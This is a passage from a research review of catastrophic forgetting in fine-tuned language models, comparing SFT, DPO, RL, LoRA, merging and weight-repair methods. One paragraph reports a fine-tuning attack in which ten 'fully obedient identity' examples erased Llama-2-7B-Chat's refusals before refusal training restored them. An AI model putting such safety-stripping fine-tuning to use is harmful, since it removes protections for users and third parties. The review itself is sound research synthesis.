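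These results show that a wrong answer is weak evidence that a fact is missing, but they don't measure forgetting, because Calderon and colleagues did not compare models before and after fine-tuning. Kaplan and colleagues tested models that don't reason before answering, so the models might have recalled some of the facts counted as forgotten if they had been able to reason first. Running the WikiProfile tests on one model before and after fine-tuning would show how much of a loss comes from storage and how much from recall.

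Such tests can mislead. A model that thinks before answering may deduce the answer by ruling out alternatives rather than recall it. Another method trains a classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activity. The classifier can learn facts from its own training examples, so researchers need to test it on facts that weren't in those examples.

### A few steps of retraining

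In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), Zheng, Cai and colleagues argue that many sudden losses are failures of "task alignment", meaning that the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task. They thought it implausible that a new task could wipe out training on 100,000 safety examples or 5,000 science questions. After a few rounds of new training, however, McCloskey and Cohen's network lost sums it had learned perfectly, so the argument is weak by itself, but the paper also reports experiments.

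In a controlled test, researchers trained a model on one invented task and then on another. Accuracy on the old task collapsed within the first 150 steps of the new training. The researchers traced most of the damage to changes in the bottom layers, nearest the input. A little more training restored accuracy on the old task, whether it used examples from that task or unrelated data.

They saw something similar with TRACE, a series of eight tasks that includes answering questions, writing code and solving mathematical problems. Accuracy on earlier tasks often fell to zero and then rebounded while the model was learning later ones.

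Their safety experiment used a deliberate attack rather than catastrophic forgetting, but it also tested whether a lost ability could be restored. They started with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refused every harmful request in a public test set called AdvBench. After they trained it for ten epochs on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity, its safety score fell from 100% to 0%. They then trained it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals written by the original model, and the score returned to about 99%.

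### Retention or a good starting point?

Quick relearning can mean that the weights kept the ability. It can also mean that the model was well prepared to learn it, since a pre-trained model picks up many new skills from a few examples. To tell these apart, researchers need to give the same retraining to a comparable model that never had the ability:

$$\text{evidence of retention} = A_{\text{forgot}} - A_{\text{never}}$$

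Here $A_{\text{forgot}}$ is the accuracy of the model that lost the ability, measured after retraining, and $A_{\text{never}}$ is the accuracy of the comparison model after the same retraining. Hetherington and Seidenberg made this kind of comparison in 1989 between lost sums and new ones.

A suitable comparison for the safety experiment is the pre-trained Llama 2 model, which has had no safety training. It already continues a refusal properly when given the opening words, so ten examples might be enough to teach it to refuse. If it reached 90% after the same retraining, only 9 of the 99 points would be evidence that the attacked model had kept its safety training.

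The 99% score also doesn't show that the model can again tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would score 100%. Testing it on harmless requests as well would show whether it can.

Facts allow a stricter test, because one fact reveals little about another. Suppose a model learned which of 200 countries each of 1,000 invented towns is in, then forgot. Each answer contains $\log_2 200$, or about 7.6, bits of information, so retraining on 100 of the towns supplies about 760 bits. If the model then also gets the other 900 towns right, nearly 6,900 bits must have come from the weights. A rule such as "refuse harmful requests" contains far less information, so a few examples can restore it even if no trace of it remained in the weights.

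The best evidence in Zheng and colleagues' study that the ability was only out of reach is therefore the recovery of the invented task after training on unrelated data. Two studies of factual forgetting also support this. In one, training on known facts about some people restored recall of facts about others. In the other, rehearsing a tenth of a set of facts brought back many of the rest. The rebounds on TRACE are harder to interpret, because a later task may retrain the model in the answer format of an earlier one. But if practice with a format is enough to restore a score, the model can't have lost much else.

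Fast losses may be easier to reverse than slow ones. Zheng and colleagues' model lost its old task within 150 steps and quickly recovered it. Fine-tuning on facts the model didn't know lowered accuracy gradually over many epochs. Palit and colleagues saw both patterns in one model, an early collapse that partly reversed and then a slow decline. The early collapse looks like lost access, and the slow decline is more likely to be erasure, although nobody has shown that those facts cannot be recovered.

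Zheng and colleagues' remedy, called Freeze, keeps the bottom layers fixed while the model learns new tasks. After plain fine-tuning on a sequence of tasks, accuracy on the old task was about 11%. It was about 22% with the best rival method and about 44% with Freeze, which updated fewer than half of the model's weights. The rivals included weight penalties, model merging and rehearsal on model-generated text. Even with Freeze, the model got most of the old questions wrong, and freezing too many layers slows new learning. Because Freeze prevents a loss instead of reversing one, the result is better evidence about where the damage starts than about whether it is permanent.

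### Removing part of the update

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, repair a model by editing its weights, with no further training. For each weight matrix, they compute the change that fine-tuning made and break it into simple patterns, each with a strength $s_i$:

$$\Delta = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{original}} = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

This is a standard technique called singular value decomposition. Random noise produces many patterns of limited strength, whereas a consistent lesson from the training data should produce a few strong ones. Abro and Tahir therefore estimate the noise level from the median strength and keep only the patterns above a threshold $\tau$. For a square matrix, $\tau$ is about 2.86 times the median. They add what is left to the original weights:

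$$W_{\text{repaired}} = W_{\text{original}} + \sum_{s_i > \tau} s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

In one matrix of a Llama model, they kept 30 of 3,072 patterns.

They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks each and retested every resulting model on nine other benchmarks. Out of 126 scores, 30 fell by at least 3 percentage points and 55 rose by at least that much. On average, the repair recovered 81% of each loss while keeping 97% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the new task. The most dramatic case was Qwen after training on medical exam questions:

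| Test | Original | After fine-tuning | After the repair | Average of original and fine-tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 93.0% | 1.1% | 81.6% | 85.9% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 53.2% | 26.4% | 60.0% | 59.2% |
| Trivia questions | 47.7% | 36.7% | 50.3% | 49.7% |
| Following instructions | 34.6% | 30.3% | 35.0% | 35.5% |
| Medical exam (the new task) | 63.1% | 75.3% | 75.5% | 75.4% |

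These results don't show that the fine-tuned model retained its mathematical ability, because the repair uses the original weights, which encode everything the model could do before fine-tuning. Discarding the whole update would restore every old ability, even one that fine-tuning had completely erased. The edit therefore supplies information about the lost ability, so the argument from recovery doesn't apply.

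The result does show that the model didn't have to lose its mathematical ability to learn medicine, since one set of weights can do both. This finding is useful to anyone who still has the original model.

The experiment also doesn't establish that noise causes the damage. Qwen scored 57.1% on GSM8K after training on Winogrande, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Abro and Tahir compared four ways of shrinking the update to about half its size or less. All four brought the score back to 90–93%, whichever parts of the update they removed. The spectral method was better at keeping what the model had gained. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the model scored 87.1% when the spectral method halved the update, compared with 60.9% for plain averaging and 50.6% for the original model.

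The fall to 1.1% on GSM8K is suspicious, because a model that still solves 26.4% of the harder problems in MATH-500 should do better on grade-school problems. It may have given its answers in a form that the scoring program missed, or stopped writing out its reasoning. Medical training also raised the HellaSwag score from 50.6% to 87.8%. This too looks like a change of format, because medical questions are unlikely to teach so much everyday common sense.

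Some repairs made scores worse. Training Qwen to judge whether one sentence follows from another lowered its score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 86.4% to 77.1%, and the repair lowered it further, to 75.2%. Training on logical reading questions left Qwen's trivia score within 3 points of its original 47.7%, but the repair cut it to 28.9%.

The repair also brought back refusals, although Abro and Tahir used no safety data. Winogrande training lowered the share of harmful requests that Qwen refused from 96.0% to 81.0%, and the repair raised it to 94.5%. For Llama, the share fell from 88.0% to 75.5%, then rose to 84.0%. Training on another task raised Qwen's refusals of harmless requests from 2.8% to 15.6%, and the repair lowered them to 4.0%. As with the mathematics, the original weights already contained the right behaviour.

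Moving back towards the original weights doesn't always help. When Harmon and colleagues mixed even a little of the original model into Qwen2.5-Coder-7B or OpenThinker3-7B, performance dropped, severely for OpenThinker3-7B. They suspect that training had moved the weights further than is usual in studies of merging.

A better test of retention would use an edit that is not derived from the original weights. The instruction vectors described earlier come closer to such a test, because they barely changed during fine-tuning, which suggests that the fine-tuned model still contained them.

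### Verdicts for the five forms

Many forgotten facts are out of reach rather than erased. They return after the model trains on other facts, which couldn't have taught it the missing ones. Some erasure is likely in models that are close to their storage capacity, and it may occur after long training on new facts that resemble the old ones. Researchers have yet to fine-tune a model until it forgets facts and then look for those facts in its internal activity.

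Whether a lost reasoning ability is erased or only out of reach depends on how it was lost. A model that stops writing out its reasoning can still have the underlying skill. In one such model, brief practice of the format, with almost no mathematics, restored nearly all the lost accuracy. When a model writes worse reasoning steps after training on short answers, it is unknown whether the decline can be reversed without showing the model new worked solutions.

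The results with altered prompts and instruction vectors suggest that the model still has two dialogue abilities, learning from examples and choosing an option as instructed, but cannot access them. Multi-turn consistency has not been tested in a comparable way. DPO partly restored it, but the preferred replies used in training are examples of good conversation, so the model may have relearned the behaviour from them rather than regained access to it.

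A model that translates into the wrong language can probably still translate into the right one, because the translations it did produce in the right language seemed no worse than before. It's unclear whether the lost comprehension of languages left out of training, such as Māori, is erased or only out of reach, because the studies described here didn't try to recover it without the original weights or more text in the language.

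Lost refusals are probably only out of reach too, because the ability to continue a refusal comes from pre-training and ordinary fine-tuning mainly changes how a reply begins. It is still unproven that the model keeps what safety training taught it about when to refuse. The comparison with the pre-trained Llama 2 model would be an easy way to test this, as long as it included harmless requests.

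## When forgetting is severe and when it is slight

Estimates of how much language models forget vary widely, and researchers disagree about whether larger models forget more or less than smaller ones. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, trained models of 1.1 to 7.1 billion parameters on five tasks in a row and found broad forgetting that increased with model size. Harmon and colleagues compared released models of 3 to 32 billion parameters with the models their developers had started from, and found mostly low to moderate forgetting that decreased with size. *CapTrack*, which covers models of 4 to 80 billion parameters, found no consistent effect of size.

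### Losses that seemed to grow with size

The five tasks that Luo and colleagues used all involve writing: simplifying a text, replying to someone in an emotional situation, asking a question that a passage answers, explaining how two sentences relate, and composing a headline. The models trained on 100,000 examples for three epochs and never returned to an earlier task. After each task, the researchers tested general knowledge with MMLU, reasoning with six sets of questions, and reading comprehension with RACE, a set of school exams. They measured forgetting as the average relative fall in the score across the $N = 5$ tasks:

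$$FG = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N}\frac{R_0 - R_m}{R_0}$$

Here $R_0$ is the score before training and $R_m$ is the score after task $m$. In BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, forgetting of knowledge rose steadily with model size, from 9.5% in the smallest version to 18.4% in the largest.

The measure makes this trend almost inevitable. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing still scores about 25%. The smallest BLOOMZ model scored 27.2% before training, so it would lose only 8% of its score if it fell to guessing. The largest started at 33.1% and could lose 24%. RACE questions also have four options, so we can calculate how much of its score above 25% each model lost.

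| BLOOMZ size | Knowledge: before → after | Reading: before → after | Share of above-chance reading score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2% → 23.8% | 36.8% → 27.3% | 81% |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7% → 24.5% | 42.7% → 30.1% | 71% |
| 3 billion | 30.0% → 24.3% | 48.3% → 31.4% | 73% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1% → 25.6% | 48.8% → 33.1% | 66% |

All four models ended up at about the guessing level on knowledge, so the larger ones lost more only because they started with higher scores, as Luo and colleagues also suggest. In reading, the largest model lost the smallest share of its above-chance score. For mT0, which has a different architecture, the share lost rose with size, from 55% at 1.2 billion parameters to 66% at 3.7 billion. The results don't show that larger models forget more, and they don't clearly show that larger models forget less.

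LLaMA 7B, a stronger model, showed severe forgetting. Its MMLU score fell from 37.3% to 24.1%, about the level of guessing, so the test could no longer detect any knowledge. Some of that knowledge may have remained but become inaccessible, because the test puts five solved questions in the prompt, and other models trained on narrow data have lost the ability to learn from such examples. The larger version of mT0 fell to 20.1%. Losing knowledge alone would leave a model guessing, at about 25%, so the way mT0 chose among options had probably changed too.

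Luo and colleagues also report that earlier training on varied instructions protects a model against forgetting. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA 7B trained on 52,000 general instructions, fell only from 39.3% to 29.9% on the same test. But BLOOMZ, an instruction-tuned version of BLOOM, forgot more than BLOOM on all three kinds of test, although it still finished slightly ahead.

### Released models, stage by stage

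Harmon and colleagues followed individual questions through training that developers had already done, rather than training models themselves. This gives a better picture of normal practice. The figures below are percentages of all test questions, corrected for lucky guesses.

| Training stage | Right answers lost | Right answers gained |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training on code (Qwen 2.5, 3 to 32 billion) | 6.4–8.0% | 4.2–6.2% |
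| Continued pre-training on mathematics (Qwen 2.5, 7 billion) | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Instruction tuning of general models (Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1) | 6.7–10.8% | 8.2–11.4% |
| Instruction tuning of the code models | 8.4–13.0% | 7.4–9.3% |
| Reasoning training from base models, with one exception | 5.4–9.3% | 10.0–15.4% |
| The exception, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 21.4% | 6.7% |
| Reasoning training from instruction-tuned models, little data | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
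| Reasoning training from instruction-tuned models, much data | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% |

Continued pre-training brought few gains outside the new subject. The code models lost correct answers on 6.8%, 7.6%, 8.0% and 6.4% of the questions at 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the losses did not fall steadily with size. But larger models had answered more questions correctly to begin with. As a share of those correct answers, the losses fell from about 13% at 3 and 7 billion parameters to 11% at 14 billion and 9% at 32 billion. The mathematics model lost nearly twice as much as the code model of the same size. In subjects such as history, law and philosophy, it lost correct answers on a fifth of all questions.

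The effect of size is clearer in instruction tuning, where larger models forgot less. Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters lost the answers to 8.5% of the questions, or 17% of those it had known, while the 32-billion version lost 6.7%, or 9% of those it had known. The loss fell even more with size in the code models, from 27% of what they had known to 12%.

The losses were largest in two categories, culture and knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B lost 25.3% of the culture questions and 20.6% of the knowledge questions, compared with 10.8% overall. These peaks didn't shrink with model size. Qwen lost 11.7% of the culture questions at 3 billion parameters and 15.2% at 32 billion. However, the category names are broader than the tests. "Culture" consists of only two tasks, judging statements about sport and recommending films, while "knowledge" includes counting objects and answering questions about short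 stories. The declines on those tasks are real, but they are weak evidence that a model has lost its understanding of culture in general.

Gains were largest in mathematics and logic. In the general Qwen models, instruction tuning changed the answers to 16% to 19% of the mathematics questions from wrong to right. Reasoning training had a larger effect. Two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters distilled from DeepSeek-R1 made the same change on about 35% of the mathematics questions, and on 20% and 29% of the logic questions. Harmon and colleagues attribute much of this to better use of the models' existing knowledge. The test conditions also contributed, because the base models answered MMLU questions directly while the trained models reasoned first.

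Reasoning training on top of instruction tuning caused little forgetting when it used little data. The s1.1 models lost 7.7% of the questions at 7 billion parameters, 5.3% at 14 billion and 3.9% at 32 billion. The two 32-billion-parameter LIMO models lost 3% or less.

With much more data, the outcome depended on the model. INTELLECT-2 lost only 1.3% but gained almost nothing, even on the mathematics tests its training was meant to improve, so it had probably changed very little. OpenThinker2, at 32 billion parameters, lost 2.9% and gained 5.3%. Two models trained to reason about code lost 17.7% and 14.9%, partly because the scoring program missed answers in the form they gave. OpenMath2, trained on mathematics, lost 28.8%, more than half of its original knowledge. The paper lists it among models trained from instruction-tuned ones, but its starting scores are identical to those of the base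 Llama model. Harmon and colleagues found no single factor behind these differences, though models trained on a mixture of subjects seemed to do better.

### Why the studies disagree

Newer models can forget as badly as the old, weak ones in Luo and colleagues' study. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) used SFT to train Llama 3.1 8B on one task at a time, for two epochs on 10,000 to 13,000 examples. Its average accuracy on other tests fell by 28 to 39 percentage points, depending on the task. Harmon and colleagues found that the developers' own instruction tuning had made the same base model forget the answers to only 10.8% of the questions.

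The range of the training data explains more. Severe losses followed training on narrow material, such as five writing tasks, a single arithmetic game or nothing but mathematics. Instruction tuning at a large company covers many kinds of request, so the model continues to train on all of them. The mixture in *CapTrack* falls between these extremes. Specialised data need not be narrow, however. *CapTrack*'s models forgot roughly as much after training on general instructions as after training on a mixture that was half legal material, and both mixtures contained many types of task.

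Training settings also matter. Luo and colleagues used a learning rate 20 times as high as *CapTrack*'s and trained for three epochs instead of one. The models, data and tests also differed, so it is unclear how much of the difference in forgetting comes from the settings.

Harmon and colleagues' sample is also selective, because developers test a model before releasing it and can discard or repair a version that has forgotten too much. Low forgetting in released models is therefore good evidence of what careful developers can achieve, but it doesn't show what will happen when a company fine-tunes a model on its own data for the first time.

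The best comparisons of model size keep the recipe the same and change only the model. The Qwen families come close, and their larger models lost a smaller share of their knowledge. Studies of translation models and pre-trained image classifiers found the same. *CapTrack* is a weaker test because it has only seven models from three families. Its large group contains a Llama and a Qwen model, while its small group contains a Gemma and a Qwen model. Llama and Gemma generally forgot much more than Qwen, so differences between families could easily hide a moderate effect of size.

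A large model can still forget severely if the training recipe is bad. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on the same three tasks, the larger model lost more percentage points every time, even though its learning rate was 20 times lower. It probably started with higher scores and had more to lose. Still, a fall of 28 to 39 points is severe at any size, and forgetting in these studies varied much more with the training recipe than with model size.

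### Supervised fine-tuning compared with DPO

*CapTrack* compared SFT with DPO using the same number of examples, share of legal material, learning rate and batch size. The models' scores fell by an average of 12.66% after SFT and 2.71% after DPO. In the main experiments, which used a lower learning rate for DPO, the drop after DPO was similar, at 2.43%, so the lower rate does not explain why DPO did less damage than SFT.

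Matched settings don't guarantee that the models learned the same amount. In its main experiments, *CapTrack* instead chose learning rates so that SFT and DPO would perform similarly in the new subject. That comparison has different weaknesses, but DPO again forgot much less.

The gradient of the DPO loss suggests a reason. If $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one, each training step moves the weights in the direction

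$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\left[\nabla\log p_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \nabla\log p_\theta(y^-\mid x)\right]$$

Here $\Delta$ measures how much more the model favours $y^+$ over $y^-$ than it did before training, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. Features that the two answers share, such as their language or layout, tend to cancel in the brackets. SFT has only the first of the two gradients, so it also teaches incidental features of the example answers, such as their length and layout. The first factor shrinks as the model favours the preferred answer more, which limits how much each pair can change the model.

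### Learning from the model's own answers

RL trains a model on answers it has just written, which researchers call on-policy data. Chen and colleagues compared RL with SFT in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU), or Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. They then tested it on the other two tasks, as well as on a set of mathematics problems and two safety tests.

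The SFT answers came from a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. For RL they used GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table gives changes in percentage points for the two larger models, and a negative loss means the model improved.

| Model and new task | SFT: gain on the new task | SFT: average loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on the new task | GRPO: average loss elsewhere |
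|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

RL learned Countdown far better than SFT did and forgot almost nothing, so learning less doesn't fully explain RL's advantage. Instruction following was the only task where SFT clearly learned more.

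Chat performance suffered in the same way. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of chat replies. After SFT on Countdown it won none, and after RL it won 42.0%. A complete collapse after about 300 training steps looks more like a change of habit than forgetting everything it knew about conversation. The model may have answered every request as if it were a number puzzle.

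### Why fresh answers do less damage

The two methods have different objectives. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, let $\pi^*$ be the distribution it should learn, and let $\pi_0$ be the model before training. SFT minimises the first expression below, and RL maximises the second:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_y \pi^*(y\mid x)\,\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

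$$J_{\text{RL}} = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward. KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}[P\,\|\,Q] = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$, measures how far one distribution is from another and depends on their order. Minimising the SFT loss is equivalent to minimising $\mathrm{KL}[\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta]$, which heavily penalises a model for giving little probability to any of the example answers. Maximising the RL objective is equivalent to minimising $\mathrm{KL}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*]$, which penalises the model for giving answers that are unlikely under $\pi^*$.

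RL is usually expected to cause more forgetting than SFT. Its form of the divergence lets a model concentrate on one peak of the distribution and abandon the others, while SFT's form makes the model cover them all. Chen and colleagues tested this with simple bell curves, using one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the model could form only a single peak, RL's objective did cause more forgetting. By the time the model had learned the new task, its overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.70 with RL's objective and by 0.64 with SFT's.

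The result reversed when the model's own distribution had two peaks, one of which already covered the old knowledge. Under RL's objective, the second peak moved to the new task and the first stayed largely in place. Under SFT's objective, probability moved from the old peak to the new one, and the overlap with the old peak fell by 0.12. Chen and colleagues think the two-peak case is more realistic because a language model can already do many things. But RL's objective also caused forgetting when they placed the new task further away.

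Suppose a model answers a question correctly in its own style 20% of the time and in another model's style 0.1% of the time, and is wrong otherwise. Raising its accuracy to 90% by making both kinds of correct answer more likely in proportion moves it a KL divergence of about 1.1 from where it started. Teaching it to answer correctly in the other model's style 90% of the time moves it about 5.9. RL tends towards the first solution because it reinforces correct answers the model already writes, while SFT on another model's answers trains it towards the second.

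Chen and colleagues found that models often forgot badly after SFT on correct answers that the models had written themselves before training began, a method they called Self-SFT. The reasoning above predicts little forgetting in this case. After learning the knowledge task this way, Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 after SFT on the larger model's answers and 0.3 after RL. Forgetting therefore depends on when the model wrote the answers, as well as on whether it wrote them.

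The gradients offer a likely explanation. Leaving out the KL penalty, the gradient of the RL objective is

$$\nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y) = \nabla\, P_\theta(\text{correct}\mid x)$$

When a model trains on fresh answers that it generates itself, the training signal vanishes once it always answers correctly, whatever wording it uses. Training on a stored answer keeps pushing the model towards that answer's exact wording, even after the model has learned other correct ways to answer. Fresh answers avoid this because they reinforce wordings the model already tends to use.

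Chen and colleagues ruled out two other differences between RL and SFT as explanations. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. REINFORCE, an older RL method that doesn't compare answers as GRPO does, learned less, but five of its six losses on other tasks were below 3 points. The sixth was 7.7 points.

Models trained with SFT forgot much less when the data were fresher. In Iterative-SFT, the model wrote new answers at the start of each epoch and trained on the correct ones. On instruction-following and knowledge tasks, two Qwen models trained this way matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. This is the paper's most practical result, since writing answers once per epoch takes less computation than writing them at every step. Training on answers saved from an RL run also worked,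 with slightly more forgetting than RL itself.

### How far the advantage of RL extends

*RL's Razor*, published around the same time, also found that RL forgets less than SFT. According to Chen and colleagues, the paper attributes this to RL's tendency to find solutions with a low KL divergence from the original model, and treats that divergence as a guide to how much a model has forgotten. In Chen and colleagues' own experiments, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. Qwen 2.5 1.5B lost 14.0 points on other tasks after Self-SFT on the knowledge task, with a divergence of just 3.0. Llama 3.2 1B improved slightly after RL on Countdown, despite a divergence of 70.6. Part of the mismatch could come from comparing different tasks, and divergence measured on the new task's prompts may be a poor guide to changes on other tasks.

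Lai and colleagues (2025) offered a third explanation, that GRPO's comparison between answers protects old abilities. The results with REINFORCE count against it.

Other evidence suggests the gap between SFT and RL isn't always large. Harmon and colleagues pooled the two kinds of reasoning model because they behaved similarly. Two of their models started from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base. QwQ, trained with RL, lost 5.4% of the questions and gained 10.3%. The model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, trained by SFT on another model's reasoning, lost 6.0% and gained 10.0%. The recipes differed in many ways, so this isn't a controlled test, but it shows that SFT on another model's answers can be nearly harmless. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, SFT was unusually destructive, perhaps because each run covered only one task.

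Training a model on its own answers doesn't always protect it either. In Lin and colleagues' study of the alignment tax, the model trained on its own best answers, much as in Iterative-SFT, but still lost other abilities. The difference may lie in the reward. A Countdown answer is either right or wrong, so the reward stops changing the model once it answers correctly, whereas a reward model's score can always go higher, so training can keep changing the model. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying only the reward.

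In the direct comparison, a learning rate ten times lower reduced forgetting in Self-SFT, but the model then couldn't match the accuracy it reached on the new task at the higher rate, even after ten epochs. This is good evidence of a trade-off, though it would be stronger if the researchers had also mixed other tasks into the SFT data, as most developers do. Chen and colleagues add that they tested only models of up to 8 billion parameters and have no general proof that fresh data prevent forgetting.

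### Replay, LoRA and merging

Many developers can't use RL because their task has no reliable reward or they lack the computing power. They usually use one of three general remedies instead.

Replay, or rehearsal, has worked best when the replayed material resembles what the model originally learned. English text protected a model that was learning Basque, and news sentences protected a dialogue model trained on news. *CapTrack* gives a less encouraging result for the kind of replay most companies can manage. Half of its SFT data was public general-instruction examples, included to preserve the models' broad abilities, but the models still forgot a good deal. Leaving those examples out of the legal mixture made some abilities worse and others better.

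One reason may be that public instruction data aren't really old data for a finished chat model. Other people or models wrote the answers, so training on them is new learning that can displace the model's own habits. A developer could have the original model answer a varied set of prompts and mix those answers into the training data. Harmon and colleagues cite *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal* (2024), which found that synthetic rehearsal reduced forgetting. The failure of Self-SFT doesn't count against this approach, because Self-SFT used the model's answers only for the new task, whereas replay would use them for everything else.

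With LoRA, the rank sets the balance between learning and forgetting. In *CapTrack*'s tests on three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, higher ranks improved legal skill more but also caused more forgetting. No rank gave the full benefit of ordinary SFT without the forgetting that comes with it.

A simple approximation shows why merging a fine-tuned model with its original can work. If $s$ is the share of the update that the merged model keeps, and the losses on old and new material are both bowl-shaped around their own minimum, then

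$$\text{harm to old abilities} \propto s^2 \qquad \text{shortfall on the new task} \propto (1-s)^2$$

Keeping half the update would leave only a quarter of the harm and lose only a quarter of the new learning. Averaging did work well for Lin and colleagues' preference-trained model and for Gemma models trained on new languages.

*CapTrack* used a more elaborate method called TIES, which discards all but the largest weight changes before merging. The trade-off looked much like LoRA's. Merging can therefore help a developer choose a balance, but it doesn't eliminate the trade-off.

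The approximation also fails once fine-tuning has moved the weights far, because the loss between the two models may no longer be bowl-shaped. That may be why merging failed for two of the three released models Harmon and colleagues tried, the code model and OpenThinker3, which often repeated words or phrases without giving an answer. The third, OpenThinker, improved slightly overall. Harmon and colleagues also suggest that two models may be too few to merge, since earlier successes often combined eight or more. A merged model therefore needs the same full set of tests as a newly trained one.
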